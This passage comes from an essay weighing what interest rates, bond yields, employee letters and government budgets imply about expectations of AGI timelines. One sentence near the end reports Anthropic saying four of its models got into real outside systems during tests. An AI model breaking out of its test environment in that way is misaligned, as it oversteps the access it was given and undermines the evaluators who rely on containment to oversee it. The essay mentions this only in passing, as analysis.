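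A sceptic would answer that signing a letter requires little sacrifice. The letter asked for the means to slow down, which a person can support without expecting to need them soon. Someone with a median estimate of 2028 and someone with a median of 2045 could have signed it with equal sincerity. As with the scientists' letter to Ursula von der Leyen, many signatures on one text aren't many separate assessments. An employee's decision to resign and give up unvested shares would be stronger evidence of what that person expects.

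### What interest rates imply

Executives and employees all work in the industry. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to find out what everyone else expects, by looking at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today. People who expect to be dead have less reason still. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. In symbols,

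r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is how much people discount the future merely because it is later, and g is the yearly growth they expect in their consumption. The term γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction.

If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and δ is zero, the real rate is 3%. If everyone becomes certain that AI will raise growth to 10% a year, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 5% chance of extinction every year, it rises to 8%. The prospect of either a good future or a terrible one pushes rates up, which makes the argument attractive but also means that a high rate wouldn't show which one investors had in mind.

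A promise to pay $100 in ten years is worth about $74 today at an interest rate of 3%, and about $33 at 11%, the rate under fast growth. In this model, investors who are unsure whether growth will be fast, as most are, will pay the average of the two prices, weighted by probability.

| Chance of 10% growth for the next ten years | Price of the promise | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $74 | 3.0% |
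| 10% | $70 | 3.6% |
| 50% | $54 | 6.2% |
| 100% | $33 | 11.0% |

A 10% chance adds only about 0.6 of a percentage point, which a change in government borrowing could easily hide, but a 50% chance would be easy to detect.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, the US government was paying a real rate of about 1.6% on 30-year debt. They concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI, aligned or not, within 30 years. By late 2025 the rate had risen to around 2.5%. They would predict a rise if investors had started to take AI seriously, but large budget deficits also raise rates, and 2.5% is still far below what the rate would be if investors confidently expected explosive growth.

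A later test gave evidence against the idea that investors were changing their minds. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the same kind of model, this means that investors, surprisingly, expected less growth after a release or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The sample of releases is small, so the result doesn't deserve much weight by itself.

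Interest rates might stay low even if AGI were close, for several reasons. The formula depends on growth in savers' own consumption, and a worker who expects AI to take her job will save more, which pushes rates down. AGI could also arrive years before it has much effect on growth, in which case a bond investor could believe Amodei's claims without changing their investments.

If the market is wrong about AGI, traders may not correct it. A trader who is sure that AGI is near can bet on long-term rates rising, but she makes money only when other investors come to agree with her, and she may run out of funds first. If she is betting on extinction, she won't be alive to spend the winnings. Most bond investors have probably never tried to estimate an AGI date, and most of the surveyed researchers hadn't either before they were asked.

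Low real rates are decent evidence that the investors with most of the money don't expect explosive growth before their bonds mature. But low rates can't show whether those investors give such growth a 10% chance or have never thought about it.

### What governments do

Government budgets can be a poor guide to when officials expect AGI, because the people who make forecasts seldom control the money, and a country may spend money to guard against something it thinks unlikely. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, thought AGI would probably arrive by January 2029, but he didn't write the 2024 spending law, in which Congress gave the administration's AI Safety Institute up to $10 million. Britain had announced more, £100 million in 2023, for the body that became its own institute, yet in 2026 its minister would say only that the possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously".

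The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic is just as hard to interpret. Nolan reports that in February 2026 Trump announced a ban on federal use of Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk. If officials believed the company was about a year from "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", cutting themselves off from it seems reckless. But officials who believed that might also be the least willing to let a private company set the terms of use. The dispute shows that the government thinks Claude matters for defence work today.

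Other White House steps fit poorly with Trump's dismissal of catastrophe warnings. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its accord with AI companies advocated steps similar to Anthropic's practice of letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Both would be sensible even if AGI were decades away, since Anthropic says four of its models have already gotten into real outside systems during tests.

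An action would be more telling if it were wasteful unless AGI is near, such as setting up an emergency fund for mass unemployment in 2028. Von der Leyen's budget speech comes closest to a direct test of a date, because her date was 2026 but the flexible budget she was arguing for doesn't begin until 2028. Someone planning around 2026 would presumably have wanted the money sooner, though the EU's seven-year budget cycle gave her little choice about when to ask.
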